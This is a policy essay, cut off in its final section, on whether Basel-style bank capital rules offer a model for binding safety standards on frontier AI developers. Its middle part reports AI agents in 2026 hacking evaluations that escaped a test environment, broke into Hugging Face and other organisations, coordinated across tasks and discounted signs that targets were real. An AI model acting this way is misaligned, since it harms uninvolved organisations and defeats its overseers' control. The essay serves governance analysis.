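# Binding risk-management standards for frontier AI developers: what bank regulation shows about whether statute-backed, internationally harmonised rules can work

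## Background: how bank standards become binding, and why they are proposed for AI

A bank capital standard sets how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, who bear its losses, rather than from depositors and other lenders. Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree these standards in the Basel Committee, which was set up in response to a bank failure and has no legal power of its own. Each country then turns the agreed text into domestic law, and a national supervisor applies that law to the banks. Some researchers now propose a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

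### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

On 26 June 1974 the West German bank supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th largest bank, but its failure had effects abroad, as Norman (2015) explains in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. The supervisor acted after German banks had closed for the day, while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Deutschmarks to Herstatt in exchange for dollars they never received. American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011) put the losses, from New York to Singapore, at some $620 million.

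The damage spread beyond those banks. New York banks began holding back payments until the relevant accounts were in credit, which nearly froze the city's clearing system. On two or three consecutive days it ran until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York clearing house let its members recall a payment the morning after sending it, so international payments were not final until the next day. London's clearing banks objected. The merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits, which used to take five minutes, now took half a day. A German authority had closed a German bank under its own country's law, and as a result banks in other countries could not rely on being paid.

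At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee. According to the Committee's own history, one early aim was that no bank should escape supervision by operating across borders. Much of Herstatt's currency trading had gone through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. In 1975 the Committee issued a paper, later nicknamed the Concordat, on how home and host countries should divide supervision of a bank's foreign offices.

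The Committee turned to capital later, partly because of a double-counting problem that *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025) explains. If a parent bank invests 10 of its own capital in a foreign subsidiary, adding the two companies' capital together counts the same 10 twice. Supervisors therefore needed to look at a banking group as a whole, which was awkward while each country defined capital differently. A debt crisis in Latin America in the early 1980s also left the Committee worried that the big international banks had too little capital, and its members wanted to stop banks in lax countries from enjoying a cost advantage. The governors approved the first common capital standard in July 1988, fourteen years after Herstatt.

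### From committee text to bank

Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and "its decisions do not have legal force". Members decide by consensus and commit to putting each standard into domestic law by a deadline the Committee sets, though they may adopt stricter rules. The Charter is not a treaty, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out, and the Committee has no legal personality. A country that breaks its commitment is embarrassed in front of its peers but has not broken a law.

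One capital rule shows how a Basel standard becomes binding. The Basel Committee's current text requires a bank to have common equity, roughly the stake of its ordinary shareholders, of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets (a measure explained below). That text does not itself bind a bank in Ohio. The obligation comes from the US Code of Federal Regulations, where the eCFR's *Minimum capital requirements* includes the same 4.5% among the ratios a national bank "must maintain". A national bank is one with a federal charter, supervised by a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The agency's examiners review the bank's figures and can order it to raise more capital. To comply, the bank may have to sell new shares, pay a smaller dividend or make fewer loans.

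In other countries, the Committee's standards have gone through more steps to become binding. *Bank capital and liquidity*, by Farag, Harland and Nixon, described the British system in 2013. The standards reached British banks through European Union law, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervised the banks' compliance.

A Basel standard can take years to become binding after the Committee agrees it. The Committee finished its most recent large package in 2017. Britain will apply its version from 1 January 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and the American version was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service published its primer *Bank Capital Requirements*. The Basel precedent for binding AI rules therefore has two separate parts. The Committee supplies a common text, and national legislatures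 and regulators make it binding, each on its own schedule.

### Capital and the capital ratio

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, mostly loans. Its liabilities are what it owes, mostly deposits. Capital, in its simplest form, is the difference between the two, and it belongs to the shareholders. When a borrower fails to repay and the bank writes off the loan, assets fall, and capital falls by the same amount. As Esho and colleagues stress, this happens at once and without anybody having to decide it. Depositors lose nothing until the capital has gone. (Regulators also count some kinds of long-term debt as capital, because its holders rank behind depositors when a bank fails.)

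Regulators compare capital with the riskiness of what the bank has bought with its funding:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

To get the denominator, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight and adds up the results. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) used five weights, from 0 to 100%, and set the minimum ratio at 8%. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%. Home mortgages had a weight of 50% because they had historically produced very low losses in most countries.

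Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 60 in home mortgages and 40 in loans to companies. Under the 1988 weights, its risk-weighted assets are 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 1 = 70, so it needs capital of 8% of 70, or 5.6. Deposits and other borrowing can supply the remaining 94.4. A company that borrowed 3 from the bank then goes bankrupt and repays nothing.

| | Before | After the loan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages (weight 50%) | 60 | 60 |
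| Company loans (weight 100%) | 40 | 37 |
| Total assets | 100 | 97 |
| Deposits and other debt | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Capital | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 70 | 67 |
| Capital ratio | 8.0% | 3.9% |

The bank can still pay everyone it owes, since it has 97 of assets against 94.4 of debt. But the shareholders have lost more than half their stake, and the capital ratio is less than half the legal minimum. To get back to 8%, the bank could sell about 2.8 of new shares and keep the proceeds in cash, which has a risk weight of zero. It could instead shrink its risk-weighted assets to 32.5, the most that capital of 2.6 allows, by getting rid of nearly all its remaining company loans. When many banks do this together, companies lose credit, and the Bank of England says such cutbacks helped make the 2007–09 financial crisis worse. If the failed loans had come to 6 rather than 3, the bank would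 have been insolvent, with 94 of assets against 94.4 of debt, and some depositors or other lenders (or the taxpayer) would have had to bear the difference.

If all 100 had been company loans, the bank would have needed capital of 8. A bank that takes more risk must get more of its funding from investors who have agreed to bear losses. AI proposals try to copy this feature more often than any other.

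Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses. They should cover expected losses through the interest they charge on loans. Farag and colleagues describe a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. It breaks even by charging slightly more than 5% interest, but needs capital to absorb the extra losses in a year when fifteen default. To set a sensible capital requirement, a regulator needs some idea of how much worse than average a bad year can be, and for bank loans it can use long records of defaults.

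A capital requirement governs where a bank's funding comes from and leaves the bank free to lend all of it. The bank in the example has lent out its 5.6 of capital along with the depositors' 94.4. Newspapers and politicians often wrongly describe capital as money that banks "set aside" or "hold in reserve", a description the economist Admati (2015) calls "patently false". Separate rules cover liquidity, which means having enough cash to meet withdrawals, and a bank with ample capital can still run out of cash. The distinction between capital and money set aside is easy to lose in discussions of AI, where a proposal to make developers "hold capital" might mean more shareholder funding, an insurance policy or a sum locked away in a trust, and these work quite differently.

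### Basel I, II and III

The 1988 agreement, now known as Basel I, dealt almost entirely with the risk that borrowers do not repay. A 1996 amendment added the risk of trading losses and, for the first time, let banks use their own statistical models to calculate part of their capital requirement. Basel II, published in 2004, extended that permission to loans, subject to the supervisor's approval, and grouped the rules under three "pillars". The first is the minimum capital requirement. The second is supervisory review, in which the supervisor looks at risks that the formula misses and can demand more capital for them. The third is disclosure, which requires banks to publish their risks and ratios so that investors can react. Basel III followed the financial crisis. The 2010 version required more common equity, added buffers above the minimum, and introduced the first international liquidity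 rules, one of which requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover a 30-day run of withdrawals. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights. The 2017 package limited how far a bank's own models could lower its requirement.

The last two changes were meant to fix flaws in the earlier rules. The Basel Committee concedes that at the height of the crisis many people had stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. Esho and colleagues show that average risk weights at the largest international banks had been falling steadily since the system began, which made those banks look safer on paper. They also report that differences in actual risk explain little of the gap between the banks' own estimates and the standard weights. The leverage ratio is a crude backstop against this, requiring capital equal to 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the weights.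 For a mortgage of 100 Swiss francs with a weight of 30%, the risk-based rule requires 2.4 francs of capital (8% of 30) and the leverage ratio requires 3, so the bank must hold 3.

The Committee has spent much of its time since 2008 limiting the freedom it gave banks in 1996 and 2004 to measure their own risk.

### The comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI developers mostly measure their own risk too. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a plan that states which model capabilities would be dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The company tests its new models for these capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the plan calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on its release. The framework resembles a bank's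 internal risk policy before a supervisor has reviewed it. Apart from the duties that the EU's AI Act and a few other laws now impose, the developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and can rewrite the document.

People looking for precedents for AI standards were drawn to Basel because it began as an agreement among officials with no power to enforce it, and much of it is now law. A newer line of argument also borrows bank regulation's mechanisms. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that AI governance has the same gap that bank regulation had before 2008. Safety frameworks deal with one company's models at a time, and little exists to catch a danger building up across several companies, such as a trick for defeating one model's safeguards that also works on competitors' models before any of the companies has reacted. Mehta also argues that finding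 a danger does not reliably lead anyone to act on it.

Mehta's remedy, meant first for the systems that developers use inside their own companies, includes a counterpart to risk-weighted assets. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. A model with a reach of 0.5 scores fifty times higher than one confined to a test environment with a reach of 0.01, if both are equally autonomous and took the same computing power to train. A higher score brings a larger "buffer", the Basel term for extra capital that absorbs losses. Mehta's buffer requires no such capital and consists of restrictions on what the model can connect to, slower deployment, more independent audits and more time and money spent on safety.

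The formula has the same weakness as the bank version. Mehta defends it by arguing that risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have proved useful in practice. They have, but regulators needed a leverage ratio and a limit on banks' models to keep them useful, and banks had decades of loan defaults to check their estimates against. Nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI to help decide whether a model's autonomy is 0.4 or 0.8. Mehta anticipates part of the problem by setting a minimum value for reach once a model is capable enough, because a sealed-off model would otherwise score close to zero. This minimum serves some of the same purpose as the leverage ratio for banks.

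Mehta acknowledges that the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and only later become statutory. It would have a coordinating body in each jurisdiction and a shared reporting format instead of a single world regulator. In the United States, the proposal assigns the work to two existing agencies, neither of which can compel a developer to report anything. Its legal standing is therefore roughly that of a Basel Committee standard that a country has not yet implemented.

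Getting bank standards past that stage required a common text, legislatures and regulators willing to enact it, and supervisors with the staff and authority to apply it to individual banks. Even then, the rules needed a major overhaul after 2008. Could standards for frontier AI developers also become law in the countries that matter and stay roughly aligned between them, and would they make a catastrophe less likely if they did?

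## Deciding what the rules must prevent: bank losses and catastrophic model harms compared

Bank capital rules are meant to prevent a bank from losing more than its owners put in and leaving somebody else to cover the rest. Anyone drafting rules for frontier AI developers has to define an equivalent event to prevent before deciding much else. California defined one in 2025, using numerical thresholds that a proposed federal bill now shares.

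### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

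- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill Anthropic is promoting in Congress has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

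Several serious harms fall outside California's wording. If a criminal group directed a model, step by step, to shut down a region's hospitals, this would not be a catastrophic risk on a plain reading of the statute, however many patients died. The weapons clause would not apply, the cyberattack clause applies only where no human meaningfully oversees the model, and the model would have stayed under its user's control. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates, so ten thousand separate AI-run thefts of $200,000 each would not count, even though they would total $2 billion. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and with it most military use.

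A fall in share values does not count as property damage, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of *SB 53*. If AI agents set off a stock market crash, the lost share value would therefore be excluded, even though this is probably the AI accident most like a banking crisis.

The definition sets a minimum level of harm but does not distinguish between harms above it. An attack that injures 51 people and an engineered pandemic belong to the same legal category, whereas a bank's capital requirement rises with its measured risk. The category should arguably be narrow, since a broad one would make companies assess harms that nobody could trace to a particular model. But the legislature also narrowed what developers must report. They must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of a model or loss of control over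 one counts only if it leads to death or injury. The only type of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A federal bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, has lower thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers some events that cause no damage, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Its sponsors cited an intrusion that became public that month. But the bill requires reports only for events outside "structured testing", as the news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, and the intrusion happened during a structured test.

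### The 2026 agent incidents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had reached the internet from a test environment that should have kept them offline, and had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account a month later, reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know what those signs meant.

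Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the time of that report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts its review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to a later Anthropic assessment.

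UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had a similar incident in a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

The rate of harmful actions varies with the model and how it is run, so these numbers don't give a single probability of harm. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and ten in 122 is about one in twelve. When Anthropic later recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software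 that ChatGPT's customers get.

Estimates that vary this much mostly reflect the conditions of each test. The companies had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that normally come with a released product. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. None of the figures measures the chance that a model in ordinary use will break into someone's computer, let alone kill 50 people.

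The incidents show that agents can carry out a real intrusion that nobody directed, and models from more than one developer have done so. They also give reason to doubt a developer's own estimate of the risk. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In July the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how the models behave, largely because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It later withdrew that reading after closer study showed that the models had tended to discount evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

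No one has yet measured how likely an intrusion is to lead to a catastrophe. Nobody died in these incidents, and no company reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents provide almost no evidence about biological weapons.

More data of this kind is coming. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. A larger count will help a regulator estimate the risk of disaster only if somebody works out how often small incidents grow into large ones. The count also depends on which developers search their records, because one that never does will have nothing to report. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure.

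### The two risks side by side

| | Bank failure | Catastrophic harm from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Shareholders first, then lenders, depositors or taxpayers | Mostly people who have no dealings with the developer |
| Whether money can repair it | Largely | Property damage, yes; deaths, no |
| Loss data | Decades of loan defaults, but few large bank runs | No catastrophe so far; a growing number of lesser incidents |
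| Speed | Losses build over years; a run can take a day | Possibly hours, and outsiders may not notice for months |
| Whether the source can be copied or act for itself | No | Yes, both |
| What the state can do afterwards | Add capital, sell the bank or wind it down | Order a shutdown on the developer's servers, but not recall copies that others hold |

A bank that has lent 100 can lose at most about 100 on those loans, however badly it chose its borrowers. The knock-on effects can be much larger, but the balance sheet shows the limit of the direct loss. The harm a developer's model could do is not limited by the size of the developer's balance sheet. Most victims of an engineered virus would never have lent the developer money or bought anything from it, so they would have had no chance to demand better terms or take their business elsewhere.

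Money can repair most of the harm from a bank failure, since a depositor who gets the deposit back has lost little except time. It repairs less of the harm from a full banking crisis, in which people lose jobs and businesses close, because deposit insurance doesn't cover those losses. California's definition of catastrophic AI risk includes both harm that money can repair, such as $1 billion in damaged property, and harm that it can't, such as 50 deaths, where paying the families is compensation only in a legal sense.

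Bank regulators have more data than AI regulators, but they too have few extreme events to learn from. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* lists only seven large American runs between 1984 and 2023, a small sample for estimating the next one. Bank regulators can at least start from their long record of ordinary loan losses, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe rest mainly on opinion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk between 10% and 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put it above 50%. If a capital requirement rose in proportion to the risk, basing it on the highest of these figures rather than the lowest would make it at least ten times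 as large.

Bank runs have become much faster. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits over ten days in 1984. Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th largest in the United States, lost 25% in one day, 9 March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve, that was more than $40 billion, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The bank's weakness had taken years to develop. Its assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and its supervisors had not understood how vulnerable it was becoming.

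Everyone can see a bank run, but AI developers can take days or months to notice an intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Anthropic took at least six months to find the intrusion of January 2026. A supervisor of AI developers therefore could not wait for trouble to become visible, and might need to check whether a company can detect it at all.

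Unlike a bad loan, an AI model can act, and it may look for ways around the controls placed on it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate tasks shared what they found and divided up the work. Some stopped working on their own tasks to help the others, while a few declined to take part. A trained model is also a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough hardware can copy and run. One concern is that a model could copy itself, but Anthropic reported in July that none of its models had copied itself out of the test environment in the incidents it had found by then. People routinely copy models, since some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

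This affects what a government can do after something has gone wrong. In 2023 American authorities put Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic into receivership and sold them to private buyers. Scott and Kortje point out in *Lender of Last Resort* that all three had sought emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, and that the loans saved none of them. The authorities could still act, because a bank owes money and a state can supply it. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its main research prototype after the July incident because it still controlled the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, neither the company nor a government can get every copy back. Even recovering every copy would do nothing about a virus that the model had already helped someone make.

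### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. A power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because others would bear most of the damage.

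Suppose a frontier AI developer's owners have $100 billion of equity in it, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its model causes $1 trillion of harm for which the company is liable. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the owners can lose at most their $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $100 million a year. The other $900 million of expected harm falls on the victims or on whoever compensates them.

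The gap widens with the size of the harm. Friedman uses two past disasters as yardsticks, Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. With the same equity and the same 0.1% chance, the figures are:

| Size of the harm | Expected harm per year | Owners' expected loss per year | Share borne by the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 million | $100 million | 80% |
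| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $16 trillion | $16 billion | $100 million | 0.6% |

To see what this does to safety spending, let x be what the company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of the accident, L the harm and E the owners' equity. In Shavell's model, the best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

while owners who care only about their average return, and who must pay for any harm they cause, will minimise

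x + p(x) × E

whenever E is smaller than L. Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the $1 trillion accident. It prevents $500 million a year of expected harm, so it is worth buying. It saves the owners only $50 million, so they will not buy it unless somebody makes them.

A negligence rule can narrow this gap. The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. If the same measure cost $80 million and the courts regarded it as proper care, buying it would remove the owners' whole expected liability of $100 million, so they would buy it. Under strict liability they would still refuse, because they would save only $50 million. At a cost of $300 million, they would refuse under either rule. A negligence rule also works only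 if courts can determine what proper care was, and no settled standard exists yet for frontier models.

Limited liability protects bank owners too, and a capital requirement makes them bear a larger share of any large loss. Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance, which Shavell (2005) analysed, are the standard remedies for other dangerous businesses and work in much the same way.

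How far the problem affects today's AI companies is debatable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment proof in the traditional sense, but the test was a loss of around $20 billion, one-fiftieth of the $1 trillion example. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) Some developers have become much more valuable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. That is more than the $1 trillion loss, but the valuation rests on expected future profits, and investors would expect far less from a company that had just caused a catastrophe. Its victims could not count on collecting anything close to its earlier valuation.

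The calculation fails completely for harm that nobody survives, because it requires someone to sue, a court to hear the case and a company with assets left to seize. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, writing for the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a disaster could leave no working legal system to enforce an award. The owners' expected payment would then be zero, whether their equity was $100 billion or $10 trillion. L has no sensible dollar value either. Developers have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die along with everyone else, but this may not deter someone who expects a rival to build the same system anyway. Elon Musk, whom Friedman quotes, explained his move into "digital superintelligence" in roughly those terms.

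Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning more than the victim lost, in smaller cases that courts can still handle. This could give a developer a reason to reduce the larger risk in advance, if smaller accidents with the same cause happen first and somebody sues. The article in Common Dreams concludes that only controls applied beforehand, such as licences and independent tests, can work against catastrophic harm. This seems right for extinction but too strong for much of what California's definition covers. A large developer could pay damages for a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in losses, and the prospect of having to do so ought to affect how much it spends on prevention.

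### Where the likeness to banking holds

Four features of banking do carry over, and they make the case for common rules even where money cannot repair the harm.

Trouble at one company can hurt people who had nothing to do with it. Silicon Valley Bank's failure set off runs at Signature and First Republic. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, concluded that a firm can spread trouble without being extremely large or closely connected to others, as Good Morning America reported. Herstatt's failure in 1974 was an earlier example. AI developers also share a reputation, and Trout suggests that an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole industry, including companies that had been careful.

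Competition discourages caution among AI developers, as it did among banks before the first Basel standard. Friedman describes a trap in which a developer that moves computing power and staff to safety work may fall behind rivals that do not. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can trust the others to do so. Trout adds that managers often stay in a post for only a few years, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing a very rare accident. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful, and it does so about equally well whether it requires capital or testing.

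Outsiders cannot easily see the risk in either industry. Investors stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios in 2008, and AI developers know far more about their products than regulators do. A bank can at least list its loans. Anthropic, by contrast, searched its models and training data for the source of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning and could not identify a single cause. A disclosure rule can make a company publish what it knows, but the developer of a frontier model may not know everything a supervisor needs to know about it.

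Finally, many companies can have the same weakness at once, as when banks around the world held similar mortgage assets before 2008. Mehta's concern about a weakness shared by several developers' models now has some evidence behind it, since models from two companies misbehaved in the same British exercise, although one model accounted for nearly all of the actions. A mistake by a supplier that served several developers could also affect all of them. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside firm.

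No company can find a shared weakness by studying only its own records. On 21 September 2026 the European Union and 20 countries called for shared methods of reporting serious AI incidents, but the United States and China did not sign, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

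## Deciding which companies and models are covered

The Basel Committee writes its standards for "internationally active" banks and leaves each country to decide which banks those are. The European Union applies them to nearly all its banks. In 2007 the United States required only banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure to follow its most demanding version, and it has since changed those thresholds. Legislators drafting AI rules also have to decide which companies to cover, but with poorer measurements. Most have started with the amount of computation used to train a model.

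### How regulators score the biggest banks

After the 2007–09 crisis, the Committee wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide to hold extra capital. It scores each large bank on size, links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. The five categories count equally. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. Banks that average 130 or more across the categories are classed as "globally systemically important", and about thirty banks are in this group. Their capital surcharge starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets and rises in steps, beginning at a score of 230.

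Suppose a bank scores 300, 250, 200, 350 and 100. Its average is 240, and its surcharge is 1.5%. If it cuts its complexity score from 350 to 290, for instance by closing out derivatives, the average falls to 228 and the surcharge to 1%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the lower surcharge reduces required capital by $5 billion.

The score uses figures from the end of the bank's financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few weeks. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve have found that the largest banks cut back on derivatives and some other business that counts towards the score in the final quarter. In the European research, the effect was stronger among banks with more to gain. A bank that trims its derivatives in December and rebuilds them in January is about as dangerous as before. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed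 averaging most items over the year instead.

The scoring can also miss banks that matter. Silicon Valley Bank was never on the list.

### Compute, revenue and spending

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

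California's line is ten times higher, at 10^26, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Whoever trains a model above that line is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tests, and so does the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York first planned to identify large developers by their spending on computing power. It switched to revenue to match California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the change narrowed the group of large developers.

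The federal proposal with the most detailed tiers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the House referring it to committee the same day. It combines all three kinds of test:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue, past 36 months | AI development spending, past 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 | No minimum | No minimum |
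| Large | Same | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Same | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier, and only the top tier would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The bill uses three-year totals, recalculated every month, which leaves less room for year-end manipulation than the bank score does. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators.

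Only a handful of models exceed the 10^26 threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, the threshold would soon cover too many models. Anthropic has since published a figure that suggests it would cover too few.

### Models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. The models below 10^26 include some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). As backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), the figure already includes reinforcement learning, so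 a broader count would not bring the models above it.

A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is over the EU threshold and presumed to pose systemic risk, but it isn't a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer in those states if it has trained at least one model above 10^26, and the word "most" allows for that. One commenter in the LessWrong thread guesses that the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, are above that threshold. But the duties mostly depend on the model. The safety framework that California requires has to cover the company's frontier models, and the company could release the smaller model without the report that must accompany a frontier model's release. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also requires a frontier model, so a risk from the smaller model would not count as one.

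A company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no obligations under any of the three state laws, however much it earned. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, since its financial tests apply only to companies that have passed the compute test.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew much the same conclusion on the day of Kaplan's disclosure. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation. The threshold can be only part of the reason, since California's rule for reporting loss of control would not have applied to an incident in which nobody was hurt. McCandlish added that Anthropic has proposed since June that the threshold for large developers' models be lowered to 10^25. He expects this to affect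 Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. That claim makes his company look good, but the proposal would also increase its compliance obligations.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers learn to get the same performance from a third of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations needs about 7 × 10^25, and it drops out of coverage with its abilities unchanged. Cheaper hardware meanwhile increases the number of ordinary models above 10^26, so a fixed threshold can become too broad as well as too narrow.

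Bank scores avoid part of this problem because they are relative, so no score changes if every bank doubles in size. A regulator could rank AI developers by their share of all training compute or spending, which would keep the list short as the industry grew. But the regulator would need figures that developers normally keep secret, and a company's score would fall if its competitors grew faster, even if its own models were no safer.

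### Companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should define its coverage primarily by company. Their sample wording has no compute test and covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

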